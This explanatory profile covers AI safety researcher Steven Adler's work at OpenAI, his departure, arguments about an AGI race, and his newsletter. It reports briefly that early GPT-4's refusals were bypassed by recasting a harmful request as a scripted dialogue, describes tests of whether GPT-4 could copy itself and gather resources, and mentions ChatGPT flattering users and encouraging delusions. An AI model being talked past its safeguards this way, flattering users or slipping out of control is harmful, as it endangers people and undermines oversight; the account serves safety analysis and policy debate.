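# Steven Adler's departure from OpenAI and the launch of the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI

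## What did Steven Adler work on at OpenAI?

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from December 2020 to November 2024. He now writes a newsletter called Clear-Eyed AI. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he publicly warned about the race to build ever more capable AI. The warning drew attention because he had helped run OpenAI's safety work, including its tests for dangerous abilities.

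Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's mission statement, which a host read aloud at the event recorded in OpenAI Forum's *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

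Much of the public record of Adler's four years at OpenAI comes from Adler himself, mainly from a long 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. Papers and staff credits from the period support parts of his account and show where his role was smaller than a quick reading might suggest.

### OpenAI in December 2020

When Adler joined, OpenAI had about 180 employees by his estimate, some 30 of them on the "applied" side that turned research into products. The company had recently begun selling outside developers access to GPT-3, a model that generates text. Within about a week, his manager, Mira Murati, called to say that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Roughly seven people left at first, including two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors, and more followed over the next two or three months.

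Adler says he knows the reasons for the split only second-hand. As he understands it, the people who left thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, without the technical means to govern how customers used the model, but they did not object to selling AI in general. OpenAI had hired Adler to manage product safety. If those people had stayed, his job might have involved mediating between the two camps.

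OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, drew Adler to the company. In it, OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Adler recalls job interviews that seriously discussed the charter, including which parts a candidate agreed or disagreed with. He took the promises at face value, which he now says was perhaps naive. He also acknowledges that OpenAI could hardly carry out the promise to assist alone, since another company would have to accept the help. That promise may no longer stand. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles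 for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) reports that they omit the pledge to stop and assist.

### Product safety

Adler divides his time at OpenAI into four phases. In the first, he worked with teams across the company to decide which uses of its models to allow, how to word the rules, how to detect violations and how to respond to them. OpenAI had no content policy when he arrived. Its terms of service ruled out obvious cases, such as illegal surveillance, but staff still had to decide what to allow involving violence, hostility towards particular groups, AI companions and erotica. Adler returned to the subject of erotica in a 2025 essay.

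To detect violations of its written rules, OpenAI had an early content filter, a classifier that scored text for how likely it was to break them. Adler remembers the filter as "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to recalibrate its thresholds, the scores above which it treated a text as a violation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter gives each of 10,000 outputs a score between 0 and 1, and that 100 of them break the rules. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches 90 of the 100 violations but also blocks 990 harmless outputs. If OpenAI raises the threshold to 0.8, the filter blocks only 99 harmless outputs but catches just 70 violations. The higher threshold lets through 20 more violations and causes 891 fewer false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how bad the violations are and how much the false alarms annoy customers. Moving a single threshold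 can't reduce both kinds of error at once. That requires a better classifier, and Adler went on to work on a new content filter and then on the moderation API, a service that developers can call to check a text.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind that service. Adler is the sixth of eight authors, and the paper lists three others (Todor Markov, Chong Zhang and Lilian Weng) as equal main contributors. The paper confirms that he took part but gives no reason to call him the system's inventor.

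The model screens for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for three of the most severe subcategories. Its designers' main difficulty was that such content is rare. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04 percent included self-harm and 0.017 percent included hateful threats. Among 10,000 such prompts, about four would include self-harm, and a filter that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms.

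Because rule-breaking texts are rare, a classifier also has few examples of them to learn from. The team therefore scored large batches of real traffic with the current model and sent human labellers a mix of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40 percent of the texts chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4 percent of texts chosen only at random. The team used the labelled texts to train the next version, then repeated the process.

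Markov and colleagues report that early versions rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Artificial training examples reduced this kind of bias but did not remove it. Only about 5 percent of the training samples were in languages other than English.

### The GPT-4 deployment

Adler next led preparations for releasing GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early use, but he did not run the full launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI published with the model, credits him as "Early stage program management lead" and Bianca Martin as release program management lead. It also credits him with work on model safety, on attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and on the system card, in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards.

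Adler says GPT-4 at first disappointed people inside OpenAI. The raw model was hard to steer, and some staff wondered whether making models bigger was still worthwhile. Once OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, Adler was "blown away" and "vaguely frightened", less by GPT-4 itself than by where the trend was heading. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast and tested early versions for OpenAI, recalls that a supposedly safe version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when he wrote the same request as a scripted dialogue. Adler agrees that the refusals were very brittle, and says OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model because GPT-4 was not ready. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* said that it was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with forbidden requests, but that determined users could still get round the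 safeguards.

OpenAI also worried about what the report calls "acceleration risk", meaning that a striking release would weaken safety standards, bring powerful AI sooner and push competitors to hurry. It recruited forecasters based on their records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect specific indicators of that risk. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicized the launch less than it had GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, and it launched without the extra delay.

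The exercise is weak evidence. The report gives the direction of the forecasts but no figures, and it describes the method as experimental. It adds that recent launches had shown that low-key publicity can achieve little when a new ability is easy for anyone to try. The credits for "acceleration forecasting" name four other people, so this was not Adler's project in particular.

Adler's recollection is the only source for the disagreement behind the forecasts. He describes "a pretty big schism" between colleagues who cared most about direct harm, such as whether someone could use GPT-4 to hurt people, and colleagues who feared that its release would start a race. Safety tests that found no problems could reassure people worried about direct harm, but not people worried about a race, because even a harmless model can start one if it is impressive enough. More months of testing therefore could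 not settle the argument.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

After GPT-4, Adler wanted to work on longer-term questions and moved to OpenAI's governance team. He says the move was inspired by conversations with Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. By his account, he and Rosie Campbell together led the team's work on dangerous-capability evaluations. Short biographies online, such as Roots of Progress Institute's first-person *Steven Adler* and Lawfare's *Steven Adler*, say that he led this testing but don't mention Campbell.

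Most language-model tests of the time were multiple-choice quizzes that a computer could mark by matching the answer exactly. They were easy to build, but Adler compares relying on them to looking for lost car keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. A model may pick the right answers about biology or manipulation and still be unable to carry out a plan with many steps. It may also have the skill being tested but fail because of a formatting error. GPT-3.5 often lost marks for misplacing brackets in JSON, a strict format for structured data, which showed only that its formatting was unreliable.

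Adler's team built longer, interactive tests and separated the evaluation from the model's strategy for attempting it, which test designers had tended to combine. The evaluation consists of the task, a definition of good performance and a way of judging it. The strategy may involve a scratchpad to reason in, worked examples in the prompt, a web browser, or permission to run code and try again. Engineers call this surrounding equipment scaffolding, and the team called the part of the software that holds the strategy a "solver". If a designer writes one strategy into the test, a low score may be due to the strategy rather than the model, and nobody can put a rival company's model through the same test without rebuilding it. Separating the two lets a tester hold the task fixed, swap in better tools or another model, and see what changes.

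GPT-4's launch tests show why scaffolding matters, since a failed test covers only one model with one set of tools. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, to find out whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The testers wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand jobs to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective at the task. But they had an earlier version than the one OpenAI released and could not train it further for the task. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that a reliable judgement would need both the released version and that extra training.

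The team's best-documented test is a game called function deduction, in which the player tries to work out a hidden mathematical rule by submitting numbers one at a time and seeing what the rule returns. If the rule were "square the number and subtract three", the inputs 0, 1 and 10 would return −3, −2 and 97. Answers are either right or wrong, so no human or AI has to judge them, and the limit on turns rewards well-chosen inputs. Adler reported solving about 95 percent of the standard problems within twenty turns and five minutes each, while GPT-4 solved roughly half within the same number of turns. Both figures are informal, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The game measures efficient reasoning, which many dangerous tasks require, but it doesn't directly test any dangerous task.

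The separation of task and strategy can also be seen outside the company. Thought Eddies (2024), a programmer's log, noted in March 2024 that OpenAI's public evaluation software was moving to solvers. Adler recommends Inspect, a testing framework with the same division, published by UK AISI (the British institute where Leung works). He still thinks companies duplicate too much of each other's work and disclose too little about the scaffolding behind their published scores. More fundamentally, he complains that a test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has decided what to do about it. By 2026, such assessments had a legal context, at least in Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks in models covered by the EU's AI Act.

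Adler contributed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing the most severe risks, as a member of the governance team. He was never on the Preparedness team, though people often assume he was, as Labenz did in the interview.

### AGI readiness and personhood credentials

That governance team, led by Miles Brundage, later became the AGI readiness team, which OpenAI has since closed. It studied what a company and society would need to have in place if somebody succeeded in building AGI. One project tried to divide AGI into levels. People who argue over when AGI will arrive often have different systems in mind, and Adler hoped that finer distinctions would make this clear. He describes the levels as something the team was attempting, not as a finished result.

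Adler also worked on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes baseline responsibilities for everyone who builds, deploys or uses such a system. Adler's role was again secondary. The lead authors are Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Brundage, and the paper lists Adler first among the contributors.

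Adler's largest research project was the personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person that doesn't reveal who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) makes the case for it. Adler is one of the paper's three corresponding authors, with Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Shrey Jain of Microsoft, in a group of 32 that included people from several universities and identity-technology firms.

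AI can now produce convincing text, faces and voices cheaply, so one fraudster can pose as thousands of people. Puzzles meant to keep out bots no longer work reliably, and demanding a passport scan from every visitor would end anonymity online. To grant a credential, an issuer, perhaps a government office, would first check that the applicant is a person who does not already hold one of its credentials. This check would rely at some point on the physical world, such as a visit in person or a passport. When a website later requires proof, the holder's device would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This confirms that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has yet used it on that site.

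Adler and his colleagues set two essential requirements for the credentials. Each issuer may give a person only one, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym on each service, so that websites cannot match their records even with the issuer's help. A forum could then permanently ban an abusive user without learning the user's name.

Most of the remaining design choices trade privacy or freedom against protection from fraud:

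- **How many issuers?** A single one would hold great power over who can take part in online life. With five, people can choose whom to trust, but a cheat can collect five credentials and run five false accounts. The paper prefers several issuers and accepts some extra fraud.
- **What happens when someone loses a credential?** An issuer can cancel and replace it easily if it keeps a record tying the credential to a name, and that record is exactly what a privacy-minded user would not want to exist. Short expiry dates reduce the need for it, at the price of more frequent renewals.
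- **What counts as proof of being a person?** World, formerly Worldcoin, a project backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's eyes and ties its credential to a cryptocurrency. Adler regards World as one version of the idea and points out that a credential needs neither feature. The chip in an ordinary passport could serve as the basis.

The privacy guarantee covers little beyond the credential itself. Websites could still track visitors through their browsers, and a dishonest website might ask for a photograph of an identity card by claiming that the credential needs renewing. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, which would make their unverified posts easier to dismiss. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme built on government papers would exclude them at first. The system also cannot stop a person from obtaining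 a credential honestly and handing the verified account to an AI, though it can limit how many such accounts each person has.

All of this depends on two assumptions made in August 2024: that AI systems cannot pass for people offline, and that they cannot break the best available cryptography. If they could break the cryptography, software could forge credentials that websites could not tell from real ones.

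## Why did Adler leave, and does the argument against an AGI race hold?

Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, a few weeks after the company closed his team, which worked on AGI readiness. He announced his departure in posts on X on 27 January 2025, where he warned about the race to build AGI but did not say why he had left.

### The closing of the team and the January posts

In October 2024, Brundage announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was resigning after more than six years. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict what its researchers publish, but the limits had "become too much" for him. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. On the question his team studied, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.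 He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute that, and he treated whether they would be ready in time as a separate question.

The team ended when Brundage left. Its economists moved to OpenAI's chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and Brundage helped hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC DFW. Fortune (2024) described the closing as a further sign that OpenAI was shifting its focus away from safety. It reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August and, citing unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o. Brundage was less critical, calling OpenAI an exciting place to work and saying he was glad to see it investing more in its safety culture.

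Adler's posts came out on the day that a cheap and very capable model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed American investors. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the posts at length. Adler called his four years at OpenAI "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and said he would miss many parts of it, but he was also "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" He called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". The posts did not accuse anyone of specific wrongdoing.

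Some press coverage gave a motive that Adler had not stated. Dunne wrote in *OpenAI researcher calls it quits, says he's 'terrified' of artificial intelligence* that Adler left mainly over the dangers of AGI, and wrongly dated his exit to the end of November. Nolan reported Adler's posts alongside earlier resignations, including that of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike was criticizing OpenAI, while Adler described a race that every lab was stuck in.

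In a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Adler told a story to show how OpenAI had changed. When he joined, new staff learned that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also a product company. About halfway through his time there, a speaker at a safety off-site told 60 or 70 colleagues that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. Adler asked who had worked there before it had a commercial business, and found about four people. He did not offer the story as his reason for leaving.

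### The argument against racing

The January posts contain a short argument:

1. No lab knows how to align AGI.
2. The faster the labs go, the less likely it is that anyone finds out in time.
3. Even if one lab wants to be careful, others can cut corners to catch up.
4. This pushes every lab to speed up, so safety needs real regulation, and the labs should be candid about what rules would work.

Adler called the situation "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, a situation is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. An invented example with two labs shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everybody. Each lab either tests its new model fully or rushes it out, and higher numbers mean a better result for that lab.

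| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. Rushing is one point better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested. A lab that switched to testing while its rival kept rushing would drop from 2 to 1.

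A penalty of more than one point for rushing would lead both labs to test instead, but only if it applied to both. If a rule binds A alone, A tests and B rushes, leaving A with 1 point and B with 4. This is why the argument is for rules that cover everyone.

The labs might also keep testing without a regulator if they face the same choice many times. Suppose each lab tests until the other rushes, and then rushes for good. A lab that breaks the truce gains one point immediately and loses one in every later round, so it does better to keep testing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But each lab must be able to see whether the other tested, and Brundage points out that labs often can't. They assume their rivals will cut corners or change their minds later. The truce also depends on there being later rounds, and a lab may not expect any if it thinks the first AGI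 will settle the contest for good.

Adler saw a small version of this at OpenAI. On The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that when a rival allowed some use of its model without a particular guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would too. If customers can already get something elsewhere, one more supplier adds little risk. Every company can reason this way, and standards fall a little each time. His example concerns product rules, though, and doesn't prove that labs would treat a possible catastrophe the same way.

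He also explained why a worried lab might keep quiet. An AI company might privately favour tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, but it depends on the goodwill of Nvidia, which makes the chips. If the company asked its rivals to join a public statement, one of them could tell Nvidia and put that goodwill at risk. Adler would like companies to admit that they are taking risks because they cannot stop the others, but he doesn't expect most of them to do so in public.

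The example depends on its numbers. The best result, 4, goes to a lab that rushes while its rival tests, which makes sense only if that lab escapes most of the harm it may cause. If its managers thought a rushed AGI could kill them too, the 4 might fall to 2.5. Each lab would then rush only if it expected its rival to rush. The labs' main problem would be mistrust, which inspections could reduce without heavy penalties.

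### Can competition make AI safer?

People who favour fast deployment dispute the claim that haste makes alignment less likely. Engineers learn how a system fails by watching people use it, and they can fix small failures before the next, more powerful system arrives. OpenAI calls this approach "iterative deployment". Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Brundage, who worries about corner-cutting, thinks AI could within years produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, if governments share the gains fairly. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

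Whether a race helps depends on how much it speeds up AGI development and alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that without a race AGI would take ten years and a reliable method of aligning it would take twelve. If a race brings AGI forward to year five and the alignment method to year eight, the dangerous gap grows from two years to three. If the method arrives in year six instead, the gap shrinks to one. Adler's argument relies on something like the first case, and Rinehart's points towards the second. Neither writer has measured the two speeds. Learning by releasing systems also works only while the mistakes are small enough to survive, and Adler doubts they will stay that small.

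Anthropic makes a different case for competition, which it calls a "race to the top". It argues that when a leading developer shows it can be both safe and successful, customers, recruits and regulators will expect the same of its rivals. Adler's newsletter post *Don't rely on a race to the top* (30 April 2025) accepts that this pressure is real. OpenAI and Anthropic were both struggling at the time with models that customers found untrustworthy, and once one company found a fix, the other would have to find one quickly.

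But such pressure doesn't make every developer adopt safe enough practices, which Adler calls the "adoption problem". Anthropic often cites its safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, as proof that others follow a good example, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler also told The Cognitive Revolution that a race to the top would work only if companies that were losing badly dropped out. If winning matters enough to them, they are more likely to gamble instead. He concludes that the race to the top needs "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices for everyone, and credits Anthropic with never having said that competition was enough.

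Anthropic's argument amounts to changing the scores in the two-lab example. If angry customers lower a careless lab's score by two points, a lab that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4, and both labs would rather test. Such a penalty is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that lies to them. It is much less plausible for a model that works well for nearly everyone but helps one buyer in a million make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers.

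Politicians have proposed both kinds of remedy. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, argues for binding minimum standards, which he says the state already uses to prevent a similar race in cybersecurity. In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Liccardo, a congressman, proposes using competition instead. Under his bill, a federal centre would identify the safest models, and their developers would gain protection from a tangle of state liability laws. That would reward the safest developers, but a developer willing to forgo the reward could still rush.

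Adler's hope that labs would be candid about regulation had already met a setback. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing the most advanced models, but he later dropped the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to publish a safety plan and could have made them liable for a catastrophe if they had acted unreasonably. OpenAI said that such rules belonged at the federal level, but Adler doubts that it would have supported a federal version.

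### Does the United States have to win?

U.S. federal and state rules do not bind laboratories in China, and for many Americans this is the decisive objection to slowing down. LawAI, a legal research institute, sets out their reasoning before rejecting it. According to that reasoning, the first country with AI smarter than people will dominate the world, perhaps forever, so coming second would be a disaster even for a country that had been careful. The loser would at best live under the winner's rule and at worst be destroyed in a one-sided war. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also names China's possible dominance of the global "AI stack", the layers of technology on which AI products run, as a major concern.

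Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns against basing a strategy on an incomplete picture of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry has used fear of China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation, and that this story may misrepresent China's aims. The argument for racing could still be right even if it benefits the industry.

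In *Contain and verify* (2025), published on 22 May, Adler considers what would happen if the United States built AGI first, and did so safely. He argues that the contest would continue because it has no finish line. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small part of the time, the United States would take little comfort in being able to do the same to China more reliably. To be secure, the United States would have to stop China from ever reaching certain abilities, and China has the same interest in stopping the United States. Adler calls this containment. Each side would also need proof that the other had given up, because a secret project might overtake it or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up.

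Whoever leads, both governments would therefore need ways to confirm that a rival is not building AGI. The same methods could let them agree not to race in the first place. In the meantime, Adler recommends common safety standards and "hardening" the world, which means making it less vulnerable to powerful AI. LawAI also thinks a race would harm both countries' interests. Brundage adds that treating the contest as winner-takes-all raises the risk of corner-cutting and of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expects Western countries to stay ahead, but thinks autocracies have enough computing power to build very sophisticated systems.

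Readers of Adler's post found its weakest point. One reader could think of no reason for China to yield. Someone replied that both countries might build powerful AI only as an international project, so that neither would have to surrender to the other. Adler says that methods for verifying restraint are very understudied, so his alternative depends on tools that nobody has properly developed. That is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to race, since a winner would need the same tools to make its victory last.

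### Would Adler have done more good by staying?

Someone can accept all of this and still think safety researchers should work inside the company. Brundage told readers that working at OpenAI was among the most useful things most people could do, particularly in safety and security, but that policy research was more often better done outside. Adler partly agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that many good safety practices are cheap and well understood, and are missing only because everyone is busy and nobody has volunteered, and he praised employees who take them on.

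His reservation is that safety staff can see very little. As OpenAI restricted information more tightly, even someone working on AGI readiness sometimes struggled to tell which models were coming and what they could do. The restrictions later became more precise, which he welcomed, but he thinks very few people at an AI company now know exactly what is going on, so employees' silence doesn't show that all is well. Employees also find it harder to learn what their colleagues believe. The smaller OpenAI he joined had ways to raise concerns anonymously and see how others felt, and he says these are no longer really an option.

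Brundage expected to lose some of his knowledge of the newest systems by leaving, but an outsider gains the freedom to publish and to criticize every company. That freedom matters most to someone who, like Adler, thinks the remedy is a rule for all labs, because no employee of one lab can impose such a rule.

### What the labs have done since

Nolan reported that, on the day Adler posted, Altman welcomed DeepSeek as "invigorating" competition and promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response. This is direct evidence that a rival's success can speed up a leading lab. It does not show that OpenAI cut its safety tests, since a company can also release a model sooner by changing its product plans.

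In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy on severe risks. The framework now allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are meaningful limits, but they tie OpenAI's minimum to the conduct of a less careful company. On a hypothetical ten-point scale, if OpenAI's safeguards were at eight and the rival's at two, OpenAI would need only a three to stay ahead. The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw the pressure Adler described, but it is not evidence that the company has ever used the permission.

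The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend not to keep such promises when they interfere with a launch. The group, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, cites GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "High", and the group says that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. This is a critic's reading of the framework, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that competition caused the lapse.

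In October 2026 David Robinson, a former colleague of Adler's, made a similar complaint in an Atlantic essay, which Reuters describes in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Unlike Adler in January 2025, he said why he was leaving, and he blamed OpenAI's culture. His experience makes him a strong witness to how OpenAI prepares its launches, but a hurried culture could come from poor management as well as from fear of rivals. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If accurate, this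 counts against the strictest version of Adler's argument, in which no lab can slow down alone, but OpenAI doesn't name any model it held back in the statement Reuters quotes.

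## Why and how did Adler start Clear-Eyed AI?

Adler began the newsletter in the spring of 2025, within about five months of leaving OpenAI. In his January posts he had said he was taking a break and asked readers which important ideas in AI safety were being neglected, and by April he was publishing his own answers to that question.

### The first issues

Adler publishes *Clear-Eyed AI* on Substack, a service for online and email newsletters. The earliest entry listed in its archive, dated 4 April 2025, is about AI companies that use their own models to help secure the computer systems those models run on. Adler wanted the companies to monitor this work for signs of deception.

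That may not have been the first issue, because the list leaves out another early essay, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution linked to it in the first week of May. A reader who had worked on such tests in 2022 commented that it was "now almost three years later", which also suggests the essay dates from early 2025. So the newsletter existed by 4 April and may be slightly older.

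On 12 April, Goldbach (2025) quoted a press report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its new model o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. On 16 April, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models.

### What the newsletter is for

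Adler describes his subject as "how to make AI go better", by which he means avoiding catastrophes and, with luck, reaching a very good future. He told The Cognitive Revolution that careful safety work should not put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and that the world needs to agree on a minimum standard for safety testing. Two of the April issues argue for such minimum requirements.

He also thinks what companies say is a poor guide to what they do. He told the podcast that they often break their voluntary commitments and may not announce it when they do. In his essay on testing, he called one of OpenAI's commitments "truly laudable", but he could not tell from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping it.

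When somebody tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, the public can't tell whether even an honest company foresaw the weakness and accepted it or had no idea it was there. Adler would like companies to publish in advance how robust they think their safeguards are, so that outsiders can tell the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company predicts a skilled attacker will need about ten hours to break its safeguards. If someone breaks them in nine hours, the company understood its product, but if someone needs only five minutes, the company didn't.

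Adler credits Brundage with the principle behind this, that people should be able to verify that an AI company's practices are safe enough even if they distrust the individuals who run it. His main example is the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves. At OpenAI, he says, colleagues were "kind of taking it on faith" that this would not happen too fast for people to keep control. He accepted that they might be right, and that OpenAI might have good reasons to keep an analysis of the question private, but he didn't know of one. He wants governments or an international body to check that such an analysis exists and that its reasoning makes sense.

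Adler can't carry out that kind of audit through a newsletter, but he can compare a company's public promises with its public reports and test products that anyone can use. He tested ChatGPT in May, after it began flattering users and encouraging delusions. He opened the resulting essay, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by asking why OpenAI hadn't caught the problem. He also admitted a deeper fear that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage".

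### The fellowship and the readers

On 23 July 2025 Adler published "AI safety and progress don't have to be enemies", with a subtitle that mentioned "some exciting personal news" and "my AI safety origin story". The news was probably a fellowship at the Roots of Progress Institute, a non-profit that trains people to write about technological and economic progress. The institute's profile of Adler gives no start date for the fellowship, but the essay's title links his subject, AI safety, with the institute's. The title also addresses many progress writers' worry that safety rules will hold back useful technology.

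Adler came to AI safety with degrees in economics from Brown University and computer science from Georgia Tech. In his Roots of Progress Institute profile, he traces his fondness for policy and philosophy to competitive debating. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he already thought AGI was important when he joined OpenAI. At first, though, much of the important work for someone with his skills was on immediate problems.

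The newsletter is free. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists it as weekly, but the archive suggests a slower pace, with 12 issues between 4 April and 12 August 2025, or about one every twelve days. Reletter's count of 30 issues by early 2026 implies much the same rate. There is no reliable public subscriber count.

Most issues are single essays on AI news, policy or research, and Adler often opens with a story that needs no technical knowledge. One essay, about letting OpenAI judge its own safety, begins with lies he nearly got away with at age seven. Another describes an afternoon he spent playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation, across the table from people playing the US president and chief of staff. He also writes for specialists, and posts the openings of essays on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

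Those readers sometimes help choose the subject. Opponents of regulation said that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills and that these would hobble innovation. Adler asked on the forum whether anyone had analysed the bills. People were interested, so he did it himself, and in July 2025 he reported that 40 percent of them barely mentioned AI.

By September 2025, the podcast *Scaling Laws* was introducing Adler as the author of Clear-Eyed AI, in an episode on the state of AI testing (Frazier and Adler, 2025). It also called him an "independent AGI-readiness researcher", so he was still using the name of the team OpenAI had closed.

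### The dispute over who controls OpenAI

That spring, Adler and eleven other former employees also filed an amicus brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. An amicus brief lets people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or arguments. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and in December 2024 the company had proposed to end that control. The former employees argued that non-profit control had been central to OpenAI's success and should continue.

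Adler's own argument, as he put it to The Cognitive Revolution, is that the non-profit has a legal duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, while the directors of an ordinary company must look after its shareholders. If delaying a model by six months would make it safer but cost $1 billion in sales, the non-profit's board could accept the loss because the delay served its mission, but a board that answered to shareholders would need to explain how the delay served them.

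This contrast is slightly overstated, because OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But in Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, so the public would still have had little power to enforce it.

OpenAI replied to such criticism that the non-profit would continue to exist and have plenty of money. Adler called this "hiding the ball", because a rich charity with no control over the company could not restrain it. He also argued that nobody would bother to remove the non-profit's control unless it limited what the business could do. That is good evidence that the control mattered to OpenAI or its investors, but weaker evidence that it had made the company's AI safer, since investors may dislike a power that nobody has ever used.

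Other critics were pressing OpenAI at the same time. On 23 April, Goldman (2025) reported that more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI changed its plan. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the December proposal would have had OpenAI's non-profit sell its controlling shares to the for-profit side. Under the new plan, OpenAI's non-profit would keep control of a public benefit corporation. Labenz, the podcast's host, thought this was a clear win for Adler and the other former employees, but saw online reactions ranging from cautious optimism to cynicism.

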